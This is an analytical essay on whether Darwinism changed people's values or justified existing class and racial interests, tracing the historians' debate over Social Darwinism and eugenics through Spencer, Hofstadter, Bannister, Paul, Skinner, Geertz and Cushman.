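# Did Darwinism change values or justify existing interests? The case of Social Darwinism and eugenics

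## Social Darwinism, eugenics and the dispute over what drove them

Social Darwinism is a label, nearly always a hostile one, for applying ideas of struggle and selection to human society. Eugenics is the programme of improving a population's heredity by encouraging some people to have children and discouraging or preventing others. Both belong mainly to the decades after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, when writers across Europe and America drew lessons from evolution about poor relief, wages, empire, war and marriage. Some of those lessons were brutal, and historians still argue about where the brutality came from. Darwin's theory may have changed what people cared about, or it may have given people with old commitments of class, race and property a better way to argue for what they already wanted.

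Non-historians tend to give simpler answers than historians do. The American politician William Jennings Bryan thought that Darwin's theory led directly to the belief that the strong may crowd out the weak. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called social Darwinism "an odious misapplication" of Darwinian thinking. According to Diane Paul (2003), in *Darwin, social Darwinism and eugenics*, few professional historians believe either that Darwin's theory led directly to social Darwinism and eugenics or that it had no connection to them, but they disagree about what the connection was and how much it mattered.

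### Four ideas and their dates

Darwin's mechanism, natural selection, relies only on observable processes. Individuals differ slightly at birth, and parents pass some of those differences on. Many individuals die from hunger, predators or disease before they breed. Those that are a little faster or better camouflaged leave more offspring on average, so their traits become more common, and over enough generations the species changes. Darwin took the name from stockbreeding, where the farmer selects which animals breed; in nature, the struggle for existence determines which ones do. Radick (2019), in *Darwinism and Social Darwinism*, stresses that the process has no overall plan. Even so, Darwin and his readers commonly assumed that it improved living things, which is why the thought of selection weakening could frighten them.

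Lamarckism, named after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste de Lamarck, is the view that parents pass on traits they have acquired through effort or from their surroundings. If good habits become hereditary in this way, better schools and housing improve a population's heredity, and it makes little sense to set nature against nurture. Otherwise, the only way to change that heredity is to change who has children. Lamarckism remained respectable for most of the nineteenth century, and Darwin himself relied on it more over time. It lost support towards 1900, after the German biologist August Weismann argued against it, and Paul connects its decline with the growing appeal of selective breeding.

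Laissez-faire is the doctrine that the state should leave markets and private contracts alone. Its supporters already had non-biological arguments, for instance that free competition keeps prices low. Herbert Spencer, a railway engineer turned philosopher, added a biological one in *Social Statics*, eight years before the *Origin*. Spencer reasoned that without the state's protection, some people would work harder, become stronger and cleverer, and pass these gains on to their children, as Lamarck's theory held, while the rest would die. "The whole effort of nature is to get rid of such", Spencer wrote of the unfit in 1850, which is as harsh as most of what later writers said in Darwin's name. Spencer also coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", which Darwin adopted at the urging of Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently.

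Economic ideas had shaped Darwin's theory before people used it to defend economic competition. In 1798 the political economist Thomas Malthus argued that population tends to outgrow the food supply, and Darwin took the struggle for existence from him. In an 1862 letter, Karl Marx remarked that Darwin had apparently rediscovered English industrial society among the animals and plants. A mill owner who cited Darwin on the benefits of competition was thus partly repeating his own class's economics, now backed by a naturalist's authority.

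Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for an idea he had promoted since 1865. He mostly wanted talented people to have large families, which he called positive eugenics. In the twentieth century negative eugenics seemed more urgent. Its supporters first favoured shutting "defectives" away during their reproductive years and then, because institutions cost money, surgical sterilization. Eugenics fits poorly with laissez-faire. Radick points out that it was in one sense a form of social Darwinism, since it responded to the fear that civilised life had weakened the struggle for existence, and in another sense an alternative to it, since it required more management of human affairs. Conservatives, liberals and socialists all supported eugenics, which makes it hard to trace the harsh uses of evolution to a single interest, such as that of employers.

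| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1798 | Malthus publishes *An Essay on the Principle of Population* |
| 1851 | Spencer publishes *Social Statics* |
| 1859 | Darwin publishes *On the Origin of Species* |
| 1865 | Galton argues in a magazine essay that talent and character run in families |
| 1871 | Darwin applies his theory to human beings in *The Descent of Man* |
| 1883 | Galton coins "eugenics" |
| 1933 | Germany's new Nazi government passes a sterilization law that eventually affects about 400,000 people, against about 60,000 in the United States |
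| 1940 | Sterilization laws exist in thirty American states, three Canadian provinces, all of Scandinavia, most of Eastern Europe, Japan and elsewhere |

### One opinion about poor relief

An English ratepayer in 1875 might have thought that poor relief did harm and, if asked why, said that it let the weak survive and multiply where nature would have weeded them out.

He may once have thought that a hungry family had a claim on the parish simply because it was hungry, and reading about evolution may have led him to care about the quality of the stock instead. In that case the theory changed one of his values. Or he may still want what he wanted before, that his neighbours' grandchildren should be healthy and out of want, but have concluded from Darwin that relief defeats this end. Then only his opinion about means has changed, and he ought to change it back if somebody shows him that the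 biology is wrong. Or he may have resented the poor rate for twenty years, on Malthus's grounds or only because of its cost, and have found in natural selection a socially acceptable reason to oppose it. That would be rationalization, because he held the commitment on other grounds and would have held it without the theory.

It is hard to tell whether someone who cited Darwin for a social opinion was persuaded by Darwinism or used it to justify a view he already held, mainly because his words would be the same in either case. Dates don't settle the question either. Spencer's 1851 book shows that a person could hold the opinion without Darwin's help, but not that this person did. Both explanations may also be partly true, if Darwinism led him to treat an old grudge as a principle.

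Darwin's own writing shows that the biological premise did not dictate the policy. In the *Descent* he wrote that asylums, poor laws and vaccination allow the weak to propagate, and that nobody who had bred domestic animals could doubt that this injured the race. But he concluded that people must bear the injury, because deliberately neglecting the helpless would damage "the noblest part of our nature". Darwin and the ratepayer share a view of the facts but disagree about how much sympathy should count, and the belief that relief weakens the stock does not by itself settle that question.

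When a politician repeats the ratepayer's argument in a speech, it can make the policy acceptable to listeners by describing it in terms they respect, whatever the politician's own motive. Historians usually call this legitimation. An argument that had no influence on the politician's own view may have been a listener's deciding reason for supporting the policy.

### Where the historians divide

Richard Weikart argues in *From Darwin to Hitler* and other books that Darwinism changed moral outlooks, above all in Germany. A larger group of scholars argues that people already held their commitments and later used Darwin to justify them.

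Hofstadter belongs partly to this group. In *Social Darwinism in American Thought*, the 1944 book that made the label famous, he argued that American defenders of unrestrained business did use Darwinian language and that it mattered to them. But he called Darwinism "a neutral instrument" that could support opposite ideologies, and he explained the success of the individualist version by saying that Americans saw their own society reflected in it. That version declined when the middle class turned against cut-throat competition in the 1890s, and the same catchwords were then used to justify expansion abroad. Hofstadter thought that whether such ideas win acceptance depends less on truth and logic than on how well they suit "the intellectual needs and preconceptions of social interests".

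John Burrow reached a related conclusion about Victorian theories of social progress. Young's *Review of Evolution and Society* credits him with showing convincingly that these theories were not a direct extension of Darwinism, although a late-Victorian "facade" made them look like one. Paul Crook's *Historical Monkey Business* (1999) treats the idea of a Darwinized British imperial discourse as a myth. In a 2015 essay for ProSocial World, he describes testing the supposed link between Darwinism and empire against books, periodicals and political speeches from the 1880s to 1914. He found Darwinian themes in talk of empire, but chiefly as slogans, propaganda and "crude theater". Very few serious works of theory that he found joined Darwin to empire, and those had few readers.

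Robert Bannister argues instead, in the 1988 preface to *Social Darwinism: Science and Myth*, that American defenders of free markets rarely appealed to Darwin. They were suspicious of the new theory, and some found it frightening. It was reformers and socialists who appealed to it openly and often, and they also accused their opponents of doing so. Leonard (2009), in *Origins of the myth of social Darwinism*, agrees, finding that businessmen who opposed reform talked instead about religion, the common good and poor boys who made their fortunes. Hodgson (2024), in *Social Darwinism Revisited*, finds that the label "social Darwinism" was also rare before the 1940s and almost always used by critics.

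Much of the dispute depends on who counts as a social Darwinist. Bannister includes only people who applied "natural selection", "the struggle for existence" or "the survival of the fittest" to society, or who otherwise invoked Darwin's authority on social policy. A colleague objected that he had defined the issue "so that no one counts". Bannister replied that the definition came from the accusers, who had charged their opponents with misusing Darwin's arguments, so it was fair to look for those arguments. Several British scholars, including Young, held instead that Darwin's science drew so heavily on Malthus and political economy that searching for citations misses the point. Bannister complained that almost everyone counts by that standard.

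Bannister (2006) later reported in *Social Darwinism* that searchable archives contain thousands of social uses of the three phrases between 1870 and 1900, far more than he had supposed. He kept his conclusion about business because so few of these passages defend ruthless competition. "Survival of the fittest" appeared in remarks on opera scenery, head-dresses and yoga, and advertisers used it for patent medicine and later for whiskey and watches. Bannister treats this as evidence that the phrase was harmless. It could equally suggest that the public had learned to hear the phrase as praise, which would have made it useful to anyone promoting a policy.

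Historians call both Crook and Bannister revisionists, and Hodgson lists them together, but they make different claims. Crook treats Darwinian vocabulary as a cover for empire or privilege, which requires that people used it. Bannister argues that the free-marketeers accused of Social Darwinism hardly used it, so it could not have hidden most of their motives. Even Paul runs the two claims together, placing Bannister beside Burrow among the scholars for whom Darwinism was "window-dressing". Both claims can be true, of different people. An imperial lecturer may have used Darwinian language to justify an old ambition, while a steel manufacturer defended his profits from the Bible. But the claims bear differently on the question of values. Darwinian language used as a cover is evidence about the speaker and the audience he wanted to impress, whereas an accusation against someone who never used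 it is mainly evidence about the accusers.

Paul concedes most of the facts to the sceptics. She accepts that every social idea people justified by citing Darwin was older than his work, that many of those who invoked him understood it poorly, and that Darwinism's main contribution to social theory was to popularise certain catchwords. But she disagrees with a clergyman, quoted by Graham Wallas in 1906, who said of Darwin's view of human evolution that "we all accept it, and how little difference it makes". In her view, old beliefs about race, the sexes and competition became more credible once people could put them in Darwinian terms, and a theory can have social power whether or not its users understand it. Her strongest support comes from Richard Evans, a historian of Nazi Germany, who argues that the Nazis took a language from Darwin more than a coherent set of ideas, and that this language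 helped the people who used it to accept Nazi policies and often to carry them out.

Arguments about who said what first too easily overlook that an old idea can still gain converts, or move from private conversation into law, once it has the authority of science behind it. Paul's account cannot by itself explain which old ideas would gain. Militarists and pacifists both cited Darwin, as did feminists and their opponents, and socialists as well as free-marketeers. She looks to circumstances for the answer, noting that readings of Darwin went from mostly individualist in the 1860s to mostly collectivist by 1900 as attitudes to the state changed. This flexibility had limits, since traditional conservatives found the theory hard to accept and the Catholic Church remained a powerful opponent.

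The view that Darwin's science made no difference is hardest to defend in the case of eugenics. Paul calls the *Origin* a crucial step on the road to eugenics. Readers who believed that progress depended on selection, and that medicine and charity had checked selection, had a new reason to fear that the population was degenerating. Even Bannister grants that "pruning humanity like so many roses" was a logical deduction from Darwin's book for anyone who could stifle the moral scruples that troubled Darwin himself. It is much less clear that the theory removed those scruples.

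## How to tell a changed value from a defended interest

A reader of the *Origin* might have lost his scruples about the weak. Whether the theory caused this change depends on how he would have felt if he had never encountered it. Three explanations of a harsh opinion differ mainly on this point.

Value reinterpretation is a change in what someone ultimately values, or in what he takes a value to apply to, that comes from a new ontology. An ontology is his account of what exists and how it works, and he states his values in its terms. The ratepayer who came to care about the stock instead of hungry families is one example. Another is a man who still wants the good of the nation but comes to think of the nation as a line of descent instead of the people now living in it. He describes the value in the same words, but the unborn now count toward the nation's good and a sick neighbour may count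 against it. Without the new theory, he would have gone on valuing what he valued before.

In an updating of means, a person changes policy because of new factual beliefs but keeps the same ultimate values. Without the theory, that person would have kept the old policy.

Rationalization leaves an opinion unchanged and only adds a reason for it. It often stems from an interest, meaning a class, racial, economic or professional commitment that the person had before learning of the theory.

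The case of a hungry seventy-year-old widow would help to distinguish three kinds of ratepayer who oppose poor relief. She will have no more children, so relief cannot make her heredity more common. A ratepayer who still wants his neighbours out of want, and has only changed his mind about how to achieve that, should therefore pay for her. One who now cares about the population's heredity and no longer about hunger has no reason to pay, and might say so. One who has always resented the poor rate will also refuse, and will probably start talking about thrift. Historians can look for people who faced a similar case.

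"Rationalization" can mean two things. In personal rationalization, someone gives a reason that isn't his real motive. In group rationalization, an idea spreads because it suits a group, though everyone who believes it may be sincere. Suppose there are fifty honest pamphlets on evolution and society, and the local mill owners reprint only the three that favour low wages. Ten years later, the young men of the district find those three in every reading room and believe them. They haven't invented an excuse, but the district's opinion now follows its employers' interests. Hofstadter had something like this in mind when he linked the success of ideas to the needs of social interests.

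Without Darwin, the personal rationalizer would have kept his opinion. The young man in the reading room might well have thought something else, though the mill owners would have looked for another doctrine to print. An idea can be useful to a class without having spread for that reason, but it is easy to assume that its usefulness explains its spread. Bannister quotes a scholar's description of left-wing intellectuals who regard social Darwinism as a justification for capitalism at its worst, whether or not the theorists themselves saw capitalism that way. To show group rationalization, a historian has to find the patrons, editors or buyers who selected the idea.

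### Six tests

The table shows what a historian would expect, under each explanation, of one person or of the people who took up the theory. Rationalization here has its personal sense.

| Test | Value reinterpretation | Updating of means | Rationalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing: did he hold the view before the theory? | No; the view arrives with a new idea of what matters | No; the view is new but the aims are old | Yes |
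| Cost: did the view hurt his interests? | He keeps it at a price | He keeps it unless the price falls on something he values more | He softens or drops it |
| Spread: do people with opposed interests agree? | Converts in different classes come to value the same thing | People who share aims agree on policy | Conclusions follow interests |
| Flexibility: does the theory serve opposite policies? | Seldom | Seldom, among people with the same aims | Often |
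| Correction: does the policy change when the science does? | Perhaps not, since the new value may survive | Yes | No; he finds another reason |
| Private and public: do his statements match? | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not, if he knows his own motives |

Timing seems the most decisive of these, but a man who published his view before the *Origin* may have got it from Malthus. In that case an earlier picture of the world changed his values, and Darwin's only confirmed the change. Or he may have held the view loosely until Darwin's theory made it a principle. It can also be hard to say when someone met a theory. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes used the phrase "struggle for life" when commenting on the conviction of English strikers in 1872, but according to Bannister he read no Darwin until 1907 and probably took the phrase from Malthus. One interpreter answers that people in the Holmes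 household must have discussed Darwin's theory constantly during his youth. If they did, it hardly matters when he first read Darwin, but nobody can now check whether they did.

One test is whether people keep a belief when it harms them, on the assumption that they abandon excuses sooner than convictions. William Graham Sumner, a Yale professor whom textbooks later made the leading American social Darwinist, almost lost his post in a quarrel with the university's president over his use of Spencer. The quarrel suggests conviction, but Bannister adds that by the mid-1880s Sumner had dropped both the Spencer textbook and his own epigrams about the survival of the fittest. This shows that he could do without the vocabulary, but it is weak evidence about his commitment to the policies. The test also fails to separate new convictions from old ones, since a man who has despised another race from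 childhood may continue to do so even if he loses customers over it. And someone who loses money may gain standing, as when a doctor gives up fees to become a national authority on heredity.

If employers and trade unionists drew the same conclusion from a theory, it would be hard to explain their agreement by their interests. But it can be difficult to know which interests were opposed. Eugenics drew support from left and right, but people who disagree about property may share a profession. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie explained British eugenics by the interests of the professional middle class. Bannister came to a similar view of the American debates. Most of the people he studied were professionals trying to establish their authority, and a claim to know the latest science set them apart from laymen and less expert colleagues. Disagreement can also mislead, because two people with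 different values may both take the theory seriously and reach very different conclusions, as Darwin and the ratepayer would.

The militarists and pacifists Paul describes all cited Darwin, which suggests that the theory settled little by itself. But catchwords can be applied more widely than arguments, so a historian who collects catchwords will find more flexibility than the theory had. Using the same idea to support opposite policies is also not always opportunism. Holmes first used the struggle for life to answer critics who called the law against the strikers "class legislation", and around 1900 he used it to defend strikes as legitimate weapons. Although this looks opportunistic, one commentator whom Bannister cites finds an older principle in the earlier piece, that law is the command of whoever is sovereign and judges should defer to it. A judge with that principle could accept a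 victory by either side.

Of the six tests, correction is the best for detecting an update of means. A reformer who wanted better housing only because its benefits would pass into heredity ought to have lost interest once Weismann convinced him that they would not. If he kept campaigning but now argued that good housing prevents disease, he probably wanted it anyway. The test is much worse for distinguishing reinterpretation from rationalization, because a new value can outlast the theory that produced it, just as people sometimes keep a moral outlook after losing the religion they learned it from. The test is also hard to apply in practice, because people may not hear of the correction or may distrust it, and officials go on applying laws whose original reasons have lapsed. When a policy does end, the cause may be a war or a shortage of money rather than the correction.

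Private papers are limited evidence of whether a writer held the values he professed. Mark Goldie, in *The context of The Foundations*, describes how the British political historians Lewis Namier and Geoffrey Elton ranked politicians' letters above their pamphlets because they thought private speech was less compromised. He objects that this treats private speech as exempt from ideology. Letter writers want to impress their readers, and someone who has deceived himself will write the same thing in his diary as in the newspaper. Even when private and public writings conflict, the conflict is hard to interpret. The journalist Ray Stannard Baker took racial disorder as proof that America needed segregation laws, although Bannister points out that Baker's own notebooks contained evidence that those laws caused the clashes. Baker may have suppressed what he knew, or he may never have connected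 the two. Much private talk also left no record. Some of Bannister's reviewers supposed that Darwinian sentiment flourished in locker rooms even though it was unacceptable in polite company. He replied that he could not prove a negative, but had searched British and American periodicals from the 1870s through the 1910s without finding support for the usual picture.

Most of these tests do not detect group rationalization. The young man in the reading room passes them because the theory did convert him. He met it before he formed his opinion, gives the same reasons at home as in public, and may change his mind when the science changes. Only the tests of spread and flexibility, which concern whole populations, could suggest that opinion in his district followed the mill owners, and the owners' printing bills would be better evidence than either.

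### A worked example with invented numbers

Since no single test is conclusive, a historian has to combine the tests, and Bayes' rule is one way to do it. The historian gives each explanation a starting probability, multiplies it by how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true (the likelihood), and rescales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent.

Suppose a writer published an opinion before he encountered Darwin's theory, later defended it on Darwinian grounds, and suffered real harm for doing so. All the likelihoods below are invented.

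| | Value reinterpretation | Updating of means | Rationalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Likelihood of the earlier printed view | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability after that evidence | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| Likelihood of the real cost | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Probability after both | 19% | 31% | 50% |

If reinterpretation is the right explanation, an earlier printed view is unlikely but possible, because a man can keep an old policy while the value behind it changes. The early date favours rationalization over reinterpretation by eight to one, and the cost favours reinterpretation by three to one. Together they leave rationalization ahead of reinterpretation by eight to three, though it is now no more likely than the other two explanations combined.

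Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once the explanation is fixed. Among rationalizers, for instance, those who printed their view early must be as likely to suffer a loss for it as those who did not. That is doubtful, because a man with a printed record has a reputation to protect and may lose more by retracting his view than by keeping it. If early publication raised the likelihood of a loss under rationalization from 0.2 to 0.5, and the other figures stayed the same, the final probabilities would be about 11, 18 and 71 per cent, and the historian would have learned almost nothing from the loss.

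The conclusion also depends on the starting probabilities. Using the figures in the table, a historian who began with 60 per cent on reinterpretation and 20 per cent on each of the other two would finish at about 41, 23 and 36 per cent. Two scholars who agree on every document about this man could therefore still reach different conclusions about him if they started with different probabilities.

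The arithmetic also rests on the assumption that either the writer's values changed or he was defending something he already wanted, but not both. There are good reasons to doubt this.

### Principles that bind people who do not hold them

Namier called the principles that politicians profess "flapdoodle". Quentin Skinner (2012), in *Moral principles and social change*, finds two separate claims in this attitude. The first is that historians may dismiss professed ideals as attempts to make conduct look moral after the fact. The second is that such ideals therefore play no causal role in what politicians do, and need not appear in the explanation of it. In an argument first published in 1974, Skinner is prepared to grant that a politician's professions are insincere, but he denies that they therefore play no causal role.

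His example is Viscount Bolingbroke, who attacked Robert Walpole's government in the 1720s and 1730s, when organised opposition looked close to sedition. Goldie explains that Bolingbroke made his campaign respectable by appealing to traditional Whig ideals that his audience already honoured. A reviewer in the New York Review of Books notes that this appeal forced him to fight Walpole over corruption and the standing army, because the political theory of the day treated these as the tools absolute rulers used to crush popular liberties. Even if Bolingbroke cared only about office, the ideals he invoked limited the grounds on which he could attack.

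In the preface to his 1978 history of political thought, Skinner made the general point that part of the problem for someone who wants his conduct to count as honourable is "tailoring his projects in order to fit the available normative language", in a passage that Goldie quotes. In *On Encountering the Past*, an interview with Koikkalainen and Syrjämäki, Skinner concluded that ideologists must use a moral vocabulary that existed before them, so it limits what they can justify and hence what they can do.

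On this account Darwinism could have altered policy without altering anyone's values. An employer who defended low wages as the survival of the fittest would have found it awkward to ask for a tariff against foreign competitors, even if he did not believe his own argument. But a speaker is constrained by his vocabulary only if his listeners respect it. If Bannister is right that American defenders of free enterprise took a risk when they used Darwinian phrases in the 1880s, those phrases did not yet convey approval to that audience. They plainly did to some German audiences later, if Evans is right about what the Nazis took from Darwin. The constraint also weakens when a phrase can justify more projects, because speakers then have less need to change their own to fit it. Skinner himself calls language a resource as well as a constraint in *Seeing things their way*.

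The historian Richard Bourke (2020), in *Max Weber and Anglophone Historiography*, replies that this concedes too much to Namier. By concentrating on people who profess ideals more or less hypocritically, Skinner treats principles as having their effect after a decision. Bourke thinks they come first, because people need principles to identify their interests. Skinner presents the Puritan businessmen described by the German sociologist Max Weber as tacticians who redescribed profit-seeking as piety. Bourke reads Weber as saying that the Puritans sincerely took success in business as a sign of salvation and chose their goals accordingly. Weber compared worldviews to a railway signalman, who switches the track along which interests then push events.

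This weakens the notion of a prior interest. If a mill owner needs some theory, even a crude one half-remembered from Malthus, to see that a low poor rate is good for him, then his interest already contains ideas, and it is "prior" only in that it came before Darwin. Bourke also argues, against explaining everything by group rationalization, that capitalism may have favoured the values that suited it, but somebody first had to find those values worth holding.

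### What self-interest leaves out

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz makes a different objection in *Ideology as a Cultural System*, arguing that explanations from interest rely on too thin a psychology. It is often hard to believe that a class consciously calculated its advantage, but saying only that its ideas "reflect" its position explains almost nothing. Picturing society as a battlefield also draws attention away from the other things ideologies do, such as defining social categories and holding groups together.

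The main rival to interest theory in Geertz's day was strain theory, which holds that people adopt an ideology to relieve the tensions of their social position. A struggling shopkeeper, for example, may cope by reaffirming his faith in the American system. Geertz thinks strain theory explains motives better than interest theory does but is vague about effects, since the same faith might equally make the shopkeeper more bitter. He argues that both theories go straight from the causes of an ideology to its consequences without explaining how its symbols carry meaning.

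Geertz deliberately takes a trivial case, the American unions' description of the Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 law that restricted them, as a "slave labor act". If interest explains the slogan, it must have deceived the uninformed, and if strain explains it, it must have excited the unreflective. Geertz doubts that anybody took it literally. He reads it as a metaphor that joins two ill-matched things, a conservative Congress and the Siberian prison camps. When a metaphor works, people see a likeness that plain description would have missed, but this one mostly failed because the two things were too different.

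Applying "survival of the fittest" to a bankrupt grocer is a metaphor of the same sort. A reader who adopts the phrase may begin to see bankruptcy as a sign that the grocer was inferior rather than unlucky, and may pity the next bankrupt less. The reader's values would then have shifted a little, without deception or much argument. Bannister applies the idea to the other side. In his view, the metaphor that succeeded was the label "social Darwinism" itself, through which reformers saw American society as a jungle that needed extreme measures to restore order.

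Geertz calls the contributions of interest-based explanations permanent, above all their insistence that ideas have roots in social position and that groups use political power to enforce their view of reality. In *“Ideology” and After*, Alexander and Taylor (2024) value his early ideas but argue that his later resistance to theorizing made them less useful for explanation. That weakness matters in the grocer's case, because a good reading of the metaphor shows how it could have affected a reader's sympathies, but not how many readers it affected.

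### Invented reasons that become real

People may make up a reason for what they did and then come to believe it. The psychologist Fiery Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, defines rationalization in these terms. Someone acting rationally works out what to do from their beliefs and desires, whereas someone rationalizing has already acted, concocts the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, and often adopts them. In one experiment Cushman describes, researchers tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. Those who believed they had picked Greece came to like Greece more. The change can also affect what people do, because in similar experiments with real choices, people were more likely to choose the same object again later.

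Raising one's opinion of Greece because of a choice one never made looks like a plain error, so Cushman asks why a mind would work this way. He answers that much behaviour comes from instinct, habit and social norms, which natural selection, reward and cultural evolution have made useful on average, and which contain information that the person has never put into words. For example, pregnant women in Fiji avoid certain seafood because it is taboo. Most of it is toxic, although the women have no precise knowledge of this. A woman who says she avoids the fish because it is dangerous has invented a reason, since that belief did not cause her behaviour. Cushman calls the invented reason a useful fiction, because the belief is largely true and she can use it to work out that she should not feed the fish to the sick. The process resembles the Bayesian reasoning above, in that a good invented reason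 must both explain the action and fit what the person already knows. If someone recoils from snakes without knowing why, the belief that snakes bite and the belief that they shoot crossbows would both explain the reaction, but only the first fits what the person knows about animals.

On this view, rationalization and reinterpretation can be stages in one man's life. The ratepayer has always refused beggars because people of his class do. He reads about selection and decides that charity spoils the stock, which gives him a reason that played no part in his earlier refusals. If he then starts to want a healthy stock for its own sake, his values have changed, and the theory helped to change them. Evidence that he held his opinion before he accepted Darwinism would not show that his Darwinism was still an excuse.

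How often this happens is uncertain. Cushman accepts that rationalization sometimes misfires, and by "useful" he means useful for biological fitness, so a class's habits need not contain truths about the people it looks down on. Thomas and Sarnecka object that rationalization sometimes produces better-adapted decisions by making beliefs less accurate. The ratepayer's belief that paupers are hereditarily unfit might spare him distress at his own door and still be false. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, doubts the strength of the evidence. Holiday preferences also differ greatly from convictions about the poor, which people form over years while others argue with them.

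A historian can still look for cases where the new reason and the old interest would lead to different actions. Suppose the ratepayer's own son is sickly and wants to marry. Resentment of the poor rate gives the father no cause to object, but concern for the stock does. If he forbids the match at some sacrifice to himself, he has probably come to believe the new reason. If he makes an exception for the boy, that reason may still be an excuse, or he may believe it but love his son too much to apply it.

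## Spencer, Sumner and American businessmen

Hofstadter thought American businessmen had picked up Darwin's vocabulary without much study. Successful entrepreneurs, he wrote in 1944, seemed to have accepted it "almost by instinct", because it had grown out of the conditions they lived in. He took this approach from the historian Charles Beard, who held that economic life changes first and social ideas follow, and who is best known for explaining the American Constitution by the property its framers owned. Hofstadter allowed that ideas "have effects as well as causes", but he called the history of Darwinian individualism a clear example of Beard's principle. According to *Social Darwinism In American Thought (1944)*, a web page about his career, he first planned to call his dissertation "The Defense of Property".

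If businessmen adopted Darwinian terms, those terms should appear in what they said and wrote about business. But a historian who expects people to adopt ideas that suit their interests may be satisfied with only a few quotations.

### The reasons businessmen gave

In an address to the American Philosophical Society in April 1959, the centenary year of the *Origin*, the historian Irvin Wyllie reported finding very little Darwin in what nineteenth-century businessmen had said about their own success. Leonard, drawing on Wyllie, describes businessmen who used Darwin to defend the economic order of the Gilded Age, the decades of rapid industrial growth after the Civil War, as "scarcer than hen's teeth". Businessmen sometimes used classical economics, though less often than the religious and patriotic arguments already mentioned. *Capitalism and Western Civilization*, an essay from the advocacy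 group the National Association of Scholars, also relies on Wyllie and adds that businessmen credited business success to good character.

Businessmen could defend their wealth better by appealing to character than to natural selection. Saying that thrift and honesty had made them rich implied that they deserved their money, which survival alone did not. Natural selection was also an awkward theory for anyone who wanted to keep his wealth, because it implied a never-ending struggle in which even the fittest firm could later go bankrupt. Bannister (1970) similarly argues in *The Survival of the Fittest is our Doctrine* that people who wanted stability and peaceful change under capitalism found little comfort in a theory of permanent struggle.

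There were exceptions, and textbooks often cite them. The steel manufacturer Andrew Carnegie argued in an 1889 essay on wealth that competition may be hard on the individual but benefits the race, because it ensures the survival of the fittest. He also argued in it that rich men should give their fortunes away while they lived, and that the state should tax large estates heavily at death. These proposals suggest that he wanted more than an excuse for keeping his money.

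The other famous example comes from John D. Rockefeller Jr., son of the founder of Standard Oil. Macmillan's *Social Darwinism, Laissez-Faire, and the Supreme Court*, a textbook chapter, reports that he told a Baptist Bible class that the company resembled an American Beauty rose, which a gardener grows by pruning the early buds around it. In the version Hofstadter printed, the remark opens by calling the growth of a large business a survival of the fittest, so it counts as social Darwinism even on Bannister's strict definition. But Rockefeller ended by appealing to "a law of nature and a law of God", and his comparison is odd for a Darwinian because natural selection has no gardener. The image suggests a company that deliberately cut down its rivals, which Standard Oil's critics accused it of doing.

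Two rich men are few examples for a class that supposedly adopted the theory by instinct. However, Wyllie's evidence covers what businessmen said publicly, and they may have left their real reasons out of speeches on how to succeed. The reformers who opposed them were sure they knew those reasons.

### Following the accusations back

In the 1880s and 1890s, reformers repeatedly accused defenders of laissez-faire of using Darwin's prestige to support their views, and later historians quoted these charges as eyewitness testimony. For his book, Bannister searched periodicals and tracked down every alleged example that earlier historians had cited. In the 1970 article he did the same with the reformers' own writings, and found that they rarely named anyone and that the few people they did name often did not fit the charge.

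Henry George is the most useful case because he did name people. George wanted to replace other taxes with a single tax on land, and in *Progress and Poverty* (1879) he complained that the theory of evolution had given new support to Malthus's old excuse for poverty. He first blamed Winwood Reade, a British author who had written that human progress was founded on the agonies of the past and had asked whether it was unjust that people now should suffer for those to come. George read this as a reason to leave poverty alone. But Bannister points out that Reade wrote in the next sentences that famine, pestilence and war were no longer necessary for progress. Reade expected people to suffer mentally, as they gave up the hope of immortality. At least two later historians of social Darwinism repeated George's mistake.

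George also named Edward Youmans, the editor of *Popular Science Monthly* and Spencer's chief promoter in America. George recalled asking Youmans what he proposed to do about political corruption in New York, and Youmans replying that they could do nothing, because it was "all a matter of evolution". Hofstadter and several other historians printed the story. Bannister thinks it misrepresents Youmans, who had written in 1881 that science does not paralyse effort but shows where effort will work. Yet Bannister also quotes a letter of January 1881 in which George was already complaining that Youmans expected the cure of social evils to take thousands of years, so George did not invent the conversation a decade later to suit his book. The reply he reported expresses a belief that society changes slowly, but not that the weak should perish.

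The evidence from Henry Demarest Lloyd, a journalist who attacked Standard Oil, is thinner. Lloyd wrote that "the survival of the fittest is our doctrine", meaning America's. A witness at a hearing on business trusts had admitted that the weakest must go first, and Lloyd presented this as a creed that business "practically professed". The educator William Torrey Harris was a follower of Hegel, but followers of Edward Bellamy, who wrote the socialist utopia *Looking Backward*, accused him of Darwinism because he had defended competition by appealing to natural law.

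Bannister takes words like "practically" and "seems" in these accusations as a sign that the reformers knew they were finding a meaning their opponents had not intended. That is probably too strong, since "practically professed" can also mean that businessmen acted as if they held such beliefs. Lloyd had some grounds for saying this about Standard Oil, though ruthless behavior is not evidence that businessmen learned it from Darwin.

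Reformers could also provoke the Darwinian arguments they complained of. In 1890 the economist Francis Walker, reviewing Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward*, took offence at a reference to the brutal law of survival. He replied that anyone who forgot what mankind owed to past struggle was "utterly lacking in the biological sense".

### Spencer before Darwin

In 1842 and 1843, Spencer published a series of letters in *The Nonconformist*, a newspaper for Protestants outside the Church of England. He argued that the state should administer justice and do almost nothing else, and that it should not support a church, relieve the poor, regulate trade or found colonies. He made the case at greater length in *Social Statics* (1851). By the time the *Origin* appeared, Spencer had been publishing these views for seventeen years.

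The dates rule out Darwin as the source, but not evolution. Spencer recalled in his autobiography that he read the geologist Charles Lyell at the age of twenty. Lyell had set out Lamarck's theory in order to refute it, but the refutation inclined Spencer to think Lamarck was right. Spencer therefore leaned towards evolution about two years before he wrote the letters. This picture of nature, which predated Darwin's, might have changed his politics. If it did, the early date of the letters would not be evidence against a change of values.

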